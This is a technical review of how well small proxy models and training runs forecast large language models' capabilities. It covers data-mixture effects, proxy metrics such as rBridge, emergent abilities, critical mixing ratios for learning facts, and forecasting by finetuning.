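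Two models trained on the same data should have similar task losses if they reach the same pretraining loss, however they reach it. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity–capability correspondence in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They also checked it using accuracy on a few easy benchmarks, and found that models with two different placements of the normalization layers followed the same trend against pretraining loss.

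The correspondence is approximate. After about 8 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, the 417-million-parameter Llama model had a slightly lower average validation loss than a similar Mamba model (3.58 against 3.63), but a higher average task loss (4.04 against 3.88). Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite Saunshi and colleagues (2024), who found that loss translated into accuracy differently when they trained models by gradually adding layers. *LLMs on the Line* measures task loss, so it cannot show that models with equal losses would be equally accurate on tasks that its small models could not do.

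### Why a new mixture breaks the link

The table shows results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues for Llama models with 417 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. The validation column is the average loss on five general text datasets, and the last column is the average task loss on the four benchmarks shown plus ARC Challenge.

| Training data | Validation loss | ARC Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA | Average task loss |
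|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 3.76 | 4.78 |

The Pile gave the lowest validation loss, partly because it was one of the five validation datasets. Yet the model trained on it had a higher loss than the FineWeb-Edu model on every benchmark. FineWeb-Edu and C4 tied on validation loss, but their average task losses differed by 0.74, with most of the gap coming from MMLU. The C4 model did better on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. A developer would pick the Pile based on validation loss, but FineWeb-Edu or C4 based on the task results, depending on which skills mattered most.

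Total loss is a more reliable guide to a model's skills when the training data is fixed than when the mixture changes. Suppose 2% of the validation tokens depend on some skill, and a model's loss is 3.00 on those tokens and 2.50 on the rest, for a total of 0.98 × 2.50 + 0.02 × 3.00 = 2.510. With the same data, a bigger model or a longer run lowers both losses, and the relationship between them stays about the same, so the total indicates how good the model is at the skill. Changing the mixture can lower one loss and raise the other. A mixture with less text relevant to the skill might give losses of 3.40 and 2.48, for a total of 2.498, which is lower than before even though the model has become much worse at the skill.

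Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared whole corpora. Moving a few percentage points of a mixture from one domain to another would presumably shift the curve less, though even removing duplicates from the Pile moved it slightly. The loss differences between such similar mixtures are also small, so a small shift could still reverse the choice between them.

Task loss avoids part of this problem because it covers only the relevant text, but it can still be misleading. If a new mixture contains more text in the style of the benchmark, the model may assign higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers. The loss on the right answers then falls, but accuracy does not improve.

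The choice of validation text can also change which pretraining corpus looks better at a given loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) took models trained on C4 and on RedPajama and plotted the same accuracies against two validation losses, one on C4 and one on code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the two sets of models followed the same curve when the validation text was C4. When it was code, the C4 models had far higher accuracy at the same loss, probably because RedPajama includes code, which lowers the loss on programs without helping much with everyday passages. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, the corpus that appeared better depended on the validation text.

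### How many tasks scale predictably

The same paper is the source of the often-cited figure that only 39% of tasks scale predictably. Lourie and colleagues took 46 benchmark tasks from Gadre and colleagues (2024) and plotted performance on each against validation loss. On 18 of them, performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. On the other 28, performance got worse as loss fell, changed direction, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or stayed low and then jumped.

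The 39% is therefore a share of tasks, classified by the shape of their curves. The researchers give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another team might classify borderline tasks differently. They also did not try to predict the performance of held-out large models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites the paper as showing that most such laws fail to extrapolate, a stronger claim than the count supports. Some of the 28 tasks follow an S-shaped curve, which the two-step method can represent if a few of the proxies are already on its sloped part. For the 18 predictable tasks, a close fit among small models doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

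The count also depends on the experimental set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from *DataDecide*, and evaluated its models on C4 so that both studies could be plotted on the same axis. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction in the older study but scaled cleanly in *DataDecide*, which offered a different number of answer options. BoolQ showed no trend in *DataDecide*, but only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer therefore has to check whether a benchmark is predictable with the models, data and question format of the planned run, rather than look it up.

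### Signal against noise

A measure is useful for small models only if it separates good recipes from bad ones by more than the random variation in a run. Heineman and colleagues use a signal-to-noise ratio, which is roughly the gap between the best and worst recipes' scores divided by the standard deviation of scores across a run's last few checkpoints.

For models with 1 billion parameters, the gap in GSM8K accuracy between the best and worst of 25 recipes was only 1.2 times the standard deviation of checkpoint noise, which explains why small runs ranked recipes so badly on this benchmark. Measuring bits per byte instead of correct answers raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, and from 1.9 to 88.6 on Minerva MATH.

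A developer can estimate the noise from the last checkpoints of a single run, without repeating the run. Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, the variation between a single run's last checkpoints closely tracked the variation within each set of models, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. They also found that noisy subjects within MMLU tended to have more mislabeled questions. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, half were among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios.

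Benchmarks with noisier scores were harder to forecast in the 13-billion-parameter model too, with a correlation of 0.65 between noise and forecast error. But a high ratio only shows that a measure separates recipes consistently. Loss on general text can consistently separate them by something other than the skill the developer wants.

### rBridge

*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* proposes a measure called rBridge for reasoning tasks. Small models rarely solve such problems, but they differ in how well they predict the text of a good solution. The method works as follows:

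1. A frontier model solves each benchmark problem and writes out its reasoning.
2. The proxy reads this reasoning and gives a probability to each token in turn.
3. Each token's loss, −log p, is multiplied by a weight based on how confident the frontier model was in that token.

For a question about divisibility, the frontier model may assign a probability near 1 to the digits adding up to 18 but divide its probability between "So" and "Therefore" as the first word of the sentence. The number then gets more weight than the choice of word. The researchers average the frontier model's confidence letter by letter, since the two models may split words differently, and rescale the weights to run from zero to one. They leave out the final answer and its formatting because these look unlike ordinary pretraining text. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on the written reasoning was 75% lower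 on average than the loss on the benchmarks' own answers, which suggests that the reasoning is closer to the model's training data.

The researchers tested rBridge on the 25 *DataDecide* recipes, using proxies with 3.7 million to 98 million parameters and targets with 1.2 billion. rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8%, and matched the other measures with 100 to 700 times less compute. With the smallest proxies, ranking by accuracy was no better than guessing. The test used ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA because scores on harder benchmarks such as MATH500 would have been too noisy even in the targets. The results therefore show that rBridge can rank data for fairly easy questions, but not whether it can do so for difficult mathematics.

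The tests with larger targets covered harder problems but did not compare recipes. For 1-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models trained on the same corpus, the researchers recorded the small model's rBridge score and the large model's accuracy every 250 billion tokens, up to 3.75 trillion. They then fitted a curve to predict the accuracy from the score. Averaged over six benchmarks, the curve explained 87% of the variance in the measurements used for fitting, and its error on held-out measurements was 1.4 percentage points. When they used the small model's accuracy instead of its rBridge score, the curve explained 30% of the variance, with an error of 3.7 points. For a 32-billion-parameter target, rBridge explained 83% of the variance, with an error of 1.5 points.

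These results are useful for deciding whether to train for longer, but less useful for choosing data. Both models improve as training goes on, so any measure that improves smoothly will correlate with the large model's accuracy. Most of the benefit came from using the frontier model's reasoning as the text, since the error at 13 billion parameters was still only 1.5 points without the weights.

In one further test, which did change the data, the researchers applied the curves fitted on the first corpus to a second one, using a 1-billion-parameter proxy and a 7-billion-parameter target. The predicted accuracy was within 1.5 points of the actual accuracy on four of five benchmarks. On the fifth, CommonsenseQA, the prediction was 54.3% and the actual accuracy was 44.6%. The method still ranked the two corpora correctly on all five benchmarks, but the test covered only one pair of corpora, and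 the large error on CommonsenseQA would be expected if the relationship between loss and accuracy changes with the data.

### Other statistics from expert solutions

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extends this idea. It also runs a small model on an expert's solution, but computes other statistics besides loss, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely tokens. Combining ten statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 measures. None requires the expert's probabilities, so the solutions can come from people or from closed models.

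The best measure on the *DataDecide* recipes and their ten benchmarks was the share of positions where the expert's token was among the top five predictions, with extra weight on common tokens. It reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Ranking by the proxies' benchmark accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do as well.

The 85% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of 80 measures after seeing how well each one ranked the same 25 recipes. Another of their experiments, which ranked 18 finished reasoning models from six families, shows how much this can matter. When they chose the best single measure using all the models' scores on six hard benchmarks, its average Spearman correlation with those scores was 0.62. When they chose the measure using four benchmarks and only some of the models,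 then tested it on the other two benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.54. A weighted combination of all 80 measures reached 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fitting, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text and 0.33 for rBridge. The weak result for web-text loss is unsurprising because these models differed in their training data and later fine-tuning.

The researchers also forecast benchmark accuracy within a single run of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, extrapolating from 80,000 steps to 1.4 million. The typical error was 2.4 points with their measures and 5.9 with web-text loss, but web-text loss was far more accurate on ARC Easy. The best measure also varied by use, so a developer facing a new kind of task would have no established way to choose among the 80 measures.

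### Capabilities without a tested measure

The proxy-metric researchers have not tested their method on long agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions with tools such as a web browser or a terminal. They also list long documents, translation and open-ended writing as untested. They have not shown that the method can choose pretraining data for hard reasoning, because *DataDecide* supports such a test only for easier multiple-choice questions. The likelihood metrics in *DataDecide* cover coding, but only short programs.

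Measures based on expert solutions are particularly hard to use for long tasks. The proxy always reads the expert's correct steps so far, so its score doesn't reflect how it would act after making a mistake. Small differences in accuracy per step also compound. If a task takes 200 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 13% of attempts, and one that gets 99.5% right succeeds in 37%, even though their average loss per step could differ by as little as 0.007 bits.

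To test a small-scale measure for such tasks, researchers would need target models that are trained on many different recipes and are capable enough to sometimes succeed. The 1-billion-parameter targets in *DataDecide* are almost certainly too weak, and training 25 much larger ones would cost far more.

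## Capabilities that appear at a threshold in the data

A likelihood metric can show improvement that accuracy misses, but only if the small model is improving. In some experiments, models learn almost nothing about a subject until its share of the mixture or the size of the model passes a threshold. Below that threshold, likelihoods stay flat too, so a developer has no trend to extrapolate.

Researchers describe at least four different things as jumps:

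- A threshold in data proportion: models of a given size learn almost nothing from a domain until its share of the mixture exceeds a critical mixing ratio.
- A threshold in model size: with the mixture held fixed, small models lack a capability that larger ones have.
- A threshold in training time: a run shows no sign of a capability for thousands of steps and then acquires it quickly.
- An apparent jump caused by the metric: the model improves steadily, but an all-or-nothing score stays near zero until the model gets nearly every part of an answer right.

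Thresholds with different causes can look the same on a graph. For example, if larger models learn a skill sooner and the developer stops every run at the same step, a threshold in training time looks like a threshold in model size. A finer score reveals steady improvement that a coarse score hides, and a longer run gets past a threshold in training time, but neither helps much if the model is too small or the relevant data is too rare.

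### Jumps caused by the metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It concludes that extrapolating from the smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the apparent jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

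Suppose a model's loss per token, L, falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability it gives to the correct token is e^(−L). If a test requires k correct tokens and errors are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is about e^(−kL). Three models of increasing size, with per-token probabilities of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, would get a ten-token answer right 0.6%, 11% and 60% of the time. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would probably score zero and appear to have no skill, even though loss improves steadily with size.

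Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on two arithmetic tasks with models from the GPT-3 family. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models' accuracy was above chance. They also found that more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, relied on either exact match with the right answer or whether the model rated the correct option most likely.

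The 92% figure shows which metrics produced the claims, but not that every claimed jump would disappear under another metric. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Since then, several groups have found jumps in loss and in the probability of the correct token. Both measures are continuous, so a developer cannot remove such jumps by choosing a better metric.

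### Biographies mixed with web text

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) provides the most direct evidence for a threshold in data proportion. Gu, Lyu and colleagues generated biographies of fictional people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, they shuffled its sentences and picked new wording from a set of templates. They mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu and trained Pythia-architecture models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test a fact, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "'s birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence exactly. Random guessing would score 0.44%.

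One set of experiments kept the mixture fixed and varied model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the models trained for 32 billion tokens on a mixture that included 320,000 biographies. Accuracy stayed near zero in the small models, then climbed quickly to above 60% once the models passed a critical size. This critical size was smaller when biographies made up a larger share of the mixture.

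They then fixed the model size and varied the share. With 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero at shares of 10%, 20% and 30%, and about 80% at 40%. The threshold could lie anywhere between 30% and 40%, since they tested no share in between. They used finer steps for models with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies, and repeated each run with three seeds:

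| Share of biographies | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 15% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 30% | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 35% | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 45% | 58.1% | 3.1 |

The curve is flat and then steep, but not vertical. A developer who stopped at 20% would have seen no effect from doubling the share and might have concluded that adding more biographies wouldn't help.

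The transition also appears in validation loss, so it is not an artifact of the metric. The overall pattern also held under different batch sizes, learning rates and learning-rate schedules. The 2.8-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models showed a similar transition, but Gu and colleagues only had the resources to train them on 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively. Both runs used less than one token per parameter, so they are weak evidence about fully trained models of those sizes.

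### More training or more repetition

Accuracy stayed near zero in two models with a low share of biographies even when Gu and colleagues trained them for longer. They extended the 70-million-parameter model's training at a 20% share to 512 billion tokens, so it saw each biography about 3,000 times. They trained the 410-million-parameter model four times as long as before, and it saw each biography about 200 times.

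They also measured how many steps the 70-million-parameter model needed to reach 40% accuracy. A power law fitted to shares of 30% and above implied that halving the share would multiply the required steps by 14. At a 25% share, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as this law predicted. In these experiments, training for longer can therefore overcome the threshold, but this soon becomes impractical as the share falls.

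Matching repetition, the correction described in an earlier section, would not have removed the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained three 70-million-parameter models, each for about 400 passes over the biographies. Accuracy was 0.5% when biographies made up 20% of the mixture, 40% when they made up 40%, and 87% when they made up 80%. The number of times a fact appeared in training mattered much less than its frequency relative to the rest of the data.

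The effect extends to simple procedures. Gu and colleagues took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. As they increased the modified collection's share of the mixture, or the size of the model, accuracy on new slope problems showed the same kind of transition. In a typical run with a 40% share, the model saw less than 5% of the possible problems but solved 60% of test problems, so it had learned a method. They found the same transition for picking the largest of 30 numbers, even though the examples made up less than 0.02% of the mathematical text. Both tasks use clean, uniform demonstrations, and it is unclear whether messier reasoning skills behave the same way.

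### Why a model ignores a rare domain

The 70-million-parameter model had enough capacity to store every biography, but using that capacity for web text reduced its loss more. Each person's five attributes hold about 46 bits of information, so 320,000 people need about 15 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), whose method Gu and colleagues adapted, found that trained models store about 2 bits per parameter, or roughly 140 million bits for a model of this size.

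Gu and colleagues treat a well-trained model as one that divides a fixed capacity of M bits so as to minimize its total loss. Suppose the facts make up a share r of the training data and web text the rest. Let p be the frequency of each fact within the facts' own domain, which is the probability that a random prediction in that domain tests that fact. If the model spends m bits on facts, its total loss is

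r × [C₁ + p(H − m)] + (1 − r) × F(M − m)

Here H is the number of bits needed to store all the facts, C₁ is the loss left on the facts' domain once the model has stored them, and F is the lowest loss on web text for a given capacity.

Using one more bit of capacity for facts lowers the total loss by rp, however many facts the model already knows. Using it for web text instead lowers the loss by (1 − r) times the slope of F, which shrinks as capacity grows because the model learns the most useful patterns first. As long as web text gives the larger reduction, the best choice is to use no capacity for facts.

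If the web loss follows a power law, F(M) = C + A × M^(−α), then its slope has size αA/M^(α+1). The model starts to store facts when

rp = (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1)

When r is small, 1 − r is close to one, so the critical mixing ratio is approximately

r_critical ≈ αA/(p × M^(α+1))

The critical ratio is proportional to 1/(p × M^(α+1)), where p is how common each fact is within its domain and M is the model's capacity. Doubling p halves the ratio, while doubling M cuts it by more than half because the larger model has already learned the most valuable patterns in web text.

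Once a model's capacity passes the threshold, each further bit goes to facts until the model has stored them all. If the facts need 15 million bits and the threshold is 140 million bits, the model goes from storing none of the facts to storing all of them as its capacity grows by 11%. This assumes every fact is equally common. In Dai and Zheng's theory, by contrast, a domain's skills range from common to rare, so they become worth learning one after another and the loss changes smoothly.

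The derivation also assumes that the facts and the web text share no information and that training divides capacity optimally. Real domains often overlap. Real training is also imperfect, which may be why the measured transitions are more gradual than the theory implies.

### Testing the threshold law

The product rp is a fact's frequency in the whole mixture. The law predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as 1/M^(α+1). To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with very different frequencies and made the biographies 1% of the mixture. For each model size, they found the most common group on which accuracy was below 80%.

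The threshold frequency fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152. A separate fit of web loss against model size gave α ≈ 0.283, so the predicted exponent, α + 1, was 1.283. Making the model ten times larger lowers the threshold frequency by a factor of 14 under the measured exponent and 19 under the predicted one. This is close agreement for such a simple theory, especially since the predicted exponent came from web loss and not from the biographies.

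The second test used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about real facts. It is hard to count how often a fact occurs in a huge web corpus, so the researchers used monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia page as a proxy. For each model, they estimated how popular a subject had to be for accuracy to reach 60%. This threshold generally fell as a power law of model size in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with a different slope in each.

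The PopQA result supports the relationship between model size and frequency, but not the claim that learning is abrupt. A model whose accuracy rose gradually with popularity would also cross 60% at some level of popularity, and that level could move with model size. The fitted trend is also imprecise. When Gu and colleagues used it in reverse to estimate GPT-4's size from its answers, the 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

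### A worked example

Suppose a fact appears in the training data at one-tenth of the frequency that a 410-million-parameter model needs to learn it. Lowering the threshold frequency tenfold requires a model 10^(1/β) times larger, where β is the exponent. This factor is 6.0 with β = 1.283 and 7.4 with β = 1.152, so the fact should become learnable at about 2.5 billion to 3.0 billion parameters. The table repeats the calculation for other frequencies.

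| How far the fact is below the threshold | Size needed, predicted exponent (1.283) | Size needed, measured exponent (1.152) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times too rare | 0.70 billion | 0.75 billion |
| 10 times too rare | 2.5 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 100 times too rare | 15 billion | 22 billion |

The choice between the two exponents makes little difference for a fact that is almost common enough to be learned, but it matters more the further the fact is from that threshold. The next section covers the difference at the size of a frontier model. With either exponent, a developer has to find the threshold for one model before predicting it for a larger one, and proxies that never learn the fact give only a lower bound on the threshold.

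### Making facts more frequent

The law implies that small models can learn more from a dataset after part of it is removed. At a fixed share, removing some of the facts makes the remaining ones more frequent. Gu and colleagues tested this on the 410-million-parameter model at a 20% share. When trained on all 1.28 million biographies, the model scored 0.42%, no better than guessing. When trained on a random 56% of them, it scored 40%, even though the test still covered everyone. With 62.5% of the biographies, accuracy was only 1.2%. The transition therefore appears when the number of facts changes as well as when the share does.

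The researchers also tested text about real people, using the opening paragraphs of 275,000 Wikipedia biographies. Besides cutting the dataset, they tried adding short entries with only a name, birth date and occupation, while keeping biographical text's share of the mixture fixed. When these entries amounted to 30% of the original text, each fact appeared about three times as often, and the model learned 20 times as many birth dates. This is useful evidence for the theory because the researchers changed only how often each fact appeared, and the number of facts learned rose much more than proportionally.

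The same reasoning suggests that proxies for factual knowledge would work better if developers shrank the pool of facts along with the model and the training run. If all three were ten times smaller, the smaller model would raise the critical ratio 14- to 19-fold, but each remaining fact would be ten times as common within its domain, so the ratio would rise only 1.4- to 1.9-fold overall. Gu and colleagues did not test this prediction. It would apply only to the facts that remain in the pool, and it assumes that the power law for web loss holds at both sizes.

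### Real domains contain many thresholds

Gu and colleagues caution that real datasets are more varied than the biographies they studied. Wikipedia contains both simple facts and difficult scientific explanations, which probably have different threshold frequencies. A model that crosses these thresholds one at a time will improve gradually on Wikipedia as a whole.

Differences in critical ratio between facts would explain how smooth mixing laws can fit domain loss well while individual facts still appear abruptly. Suppose a domain has 1,000 facts whose critical ratios are spread evenly between 0% and 50%. Raising the domain's share from 20% to 21% adds 20 new facts, about 2% of the total, so the average shows no noticeable threshold. A developer who cares about one of those facts, or about a skill that depends on a few of them, would still see it go from absent to present.

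Thresholds should be easiest to see in domains whose items are similar and equally common. A large database of uniform records might behave like the synthetic biographies, while a broad category such as "code" probably would not.

### The number of different tasks

A threshold can also depend on how varied the data is. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of numbers generated by linear equations. Each sequence contained up to 16 examples from one hidden equation, and the model had to predict each output from the earlier examples. They varied the number of different equations in the training data and tested the models on new equations.

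Models trained on few equations treated every new problem as one they had trained on, so they did badly on unfamiliar ones. Models trained on many equations learned something close to ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any equation of this kind. The threshold was between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ equations, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Training on more examples of the same equations moved the models closer to ridge regression above the threshold and further from it below.

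A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² equations, which is the opposite of the effect of model size in the biography experiments. This is perhaps because a larger model can keep relying on memorized equations as their number grows. Larger models therefore don't always need less of a given kind of data. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to count the "tasks" in a language corpus, so their numbers cannot be applied to a real data mixture.

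Still, the result supports the earlier warning that a reduced pool of documents may have too little variety for a proxy to learn a general method.

### Chance and the idea of a single threshold

A capability can appear at very different times in training runs that differ only in their random seed. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the training step at which the ability appeared varied between seeds.

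The probability of the correct number stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next, so this was a real jump in a continuous measure. It coincided with changes in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence each prediction. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the improvement by copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it. This suggests that the model already had most of what it needed and that one missing piece kept it from improving sooner. The tests used elementary skills and models below 1 billion parameters.

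In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied how chance interacts with the data mixture. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU-style questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the smaller models scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one still near 0% and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. When the share was above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably reached this level with only 10%, so the larger model needed a smaller share, as in the experiments with biographies. However, the jump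 mostly reflects models learning to use the answer format, and resetting two layers of a trained model only approximates pretraining from scratch.

The two groups also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, but the overall training loss varied smoothly between runs.

Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, and varied the share of sentences that favored the correct grammatical rule over a simpler, wrong one. Average accuracy on test sentences jumped from near 0% to about 80% when that share reached 10%. But some training runs learned the correct rule and others the wrong one, depending on the random seed, even when all the relevant sentences favored the correct rule.

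In these results, a capability appears with a probability that depends on the mixture, model size and length of training, rather than at a single threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a capability appears in none of the runs with 5% code, 30% of those with 10%, 70% of those with 15% and all of those with 20%. A developer who trains one model at each share has a 30% chance of first seeing the capability at 10% code, a 49% chance at 15% and a 21% chance at 20%. In 9% of such experiments, the run at 10% succeeds and the run at 15% fails, so adding code seems to remove the capability.

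When only some training runs acquire a capability, "the threshold" could mean the data share at which success becomes possible, likely, or almost certain. Zhao and colleagues found that the first two can be far apart. When they trained models to add long numbers, some runs succeeded as soon as the network had three layers or two attention heads per layer, but success became the most common outcome only in larger networks. The proportion of successful runs mostly rose gradually in between. Training enough small models can therefore show that a capability is possible well before a typical run has it. For a capability that appears in 5% of runs, a developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

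Accuracy on the biographies was much more consistent, varying by only about 3 percentage points between seeds. One likely reason is that this accuracy averages over more than a million facts, so luck with individual facts cancels out, while continuing a sequence or applying a grammatical rule is a single skill that a model either has or lacks. Gu and colleagues repeated only the 70-million-parameter runs, with three seeds, so they could have missed rare exceptions. Developers usually train the target model only once, so even an exact forecast of the probability that it learns a single skill would leave them unsure of the outcome.

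## Whether small runs could foresee a threshold at frontier scale

A developer could in principle forecast a capability that none of their small models has. The forecast would work if five things were true:

1. Someone has named the capability and the data that feeds it.
2. Small models show a signal before they reach the threshold, or cross it when the developer raises the data's share.
3. The threshold moves with model size by a known law.
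4. The proxies match the target run in repetition, tuning and measurement.
5. The remaining error is small enough to act on.

All five have to hold for the same capability, and so far the best evidence for them comes from simple facts.

### Naming the capability and its data

For a simple fact, the relevant data is any text that states it. Gu and colleagues could set the frequency of each fact because they generated the biographies themselves. Broader abilities can come from text that nobody would label as relevant. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, a 2019 model, learned basic French from occasional scraps of French in its English training documents. A developer who sorted those documents by language would have estimated the share of French at near zero and expected the model to learn none.

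Dangerous capabilities are harder to tie to particular data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured knowledge related to biological weapons with WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions. They point out that the questions cover facts, but real misuse might also require a model to interpret images and use tools. A developer can list the papers that supply the facts, but probably not the text that would teach a model to plan and troubleshoot a long laboratory project.

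Researchers also cannot use small runs to forecast a capability that nobody has thought to test, though they can use them to answer narrower questions, such as whether a mixture with 0.05% virology text would teach virology to a model of a given size.

### Pushing small models over the threshold

A developer could use the relation that Gu and colleagues derived by training models of several small sizes and raising the domain's share at each size until the model learns the domain. The share at which this happens is the critical mixing ratio for that size. The developer could then extrapolate these ratios to the target model's size and compare the result with the planned share.

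The choice of what to extrapolate matters. Rearranging the condition from the previous section gives

r/(1 − r) = αA/(p × M^(α+1))

so the quantity that follows a power law is the domain's share divided by the share of everything else. For a large model the critical ratio r is tiny, and the two are almost equal. Small models need large shares, and there they differ considerably. The table uses invented numbers and an exponent of 1.2.

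| Model size (parameters) | r/(1 − r) at the threshold | Critical mixing ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.927 | 48% |
| 160 million | 0.344 | 26% |
| 410 million | 0.111 | 10% |
| 7 billion (forecast) | 0.0037 | 0.37% |
| 70 billion (forecast) | 0.00023 | 0.023% |

If the planned share is 0.05%, the capability should be absent at 7 billion parameters and present at 70 billion. A developer who fitted a power law to the ratios in the last column would forecast a threshold of 0.11% at 70 billion, and so would wrongly expect the capability to be absent at that size too.

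A smooth mixing law fitted only to shares below the threshold would fail to predict the threshold, because changing the share has almost no effect on the score in that range. For Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter models, a line through the scores at shares of up to 20% predicts a score of 0.4% at a share of 45%, where the actual score was 58%. More runs below the threshold would only measure that small effect more precisely.

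The experiment assumes that the small model fails to learn the domain only because other text is a better use of its capacity. If the capability also depends on general skills, such as following a long argument, a small model may lack those skills whatever the domain's share of the training data. Raising the share makes this worse, because a small model trained on 48% virology learns from much less other text.

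### Finetuning as a preview

A developer can also finetune a small model towards a capability, which means training it further on examples of the task after pretraining. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tried this on models that did no better than chance on a benchmark when given a few worked examples in the prompt. Finetuned models began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and therefore at a weaker stage, than models that were only prompted. With more finetuning examples, they began to beat chance at an even higher loss.

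Snell and colleagues described accuracy as flat up to some loss and rising after it:

accuracy = B + A × max(L* − L, 0)

Here L is the pretraining loss, L* is the loss at which improvement begins, B is the score before that point, and A sets how fast accuracy rises. They then fitted L* to the number of finetuning examples, n:

L*(n) = k × (log n)^a + c

Setting n to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast for a model without finetuning.

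They fitted these formulas to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, none of which did meaningfully better than chance on the four benchmarks. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions did, so the researchers could check the forecasts. All four forecasts of L* were within 0.1 nats of the observed value (nats are the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). They also left out the later checkpoints to measure how far ahead the method worked.

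| Benchmark | Compute at the threshold, as a multiple of the compute behind the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, even the longest of these leads corresponds to a model only about twice as large. Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts, which spanned a 1,000-fold increase in compute but were for tasks on which its small models already beat chance.

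One of their tests compared the two versions of OpenLLaMA, which differ only in their pretraining data. From the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, the method correctly predicted that the second version would start improving on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, with loss measured on C4 for both. This is direct evidence that small models can be used to predict how data moves a threshold, but it covers only one pair of corpora and one benchmark.

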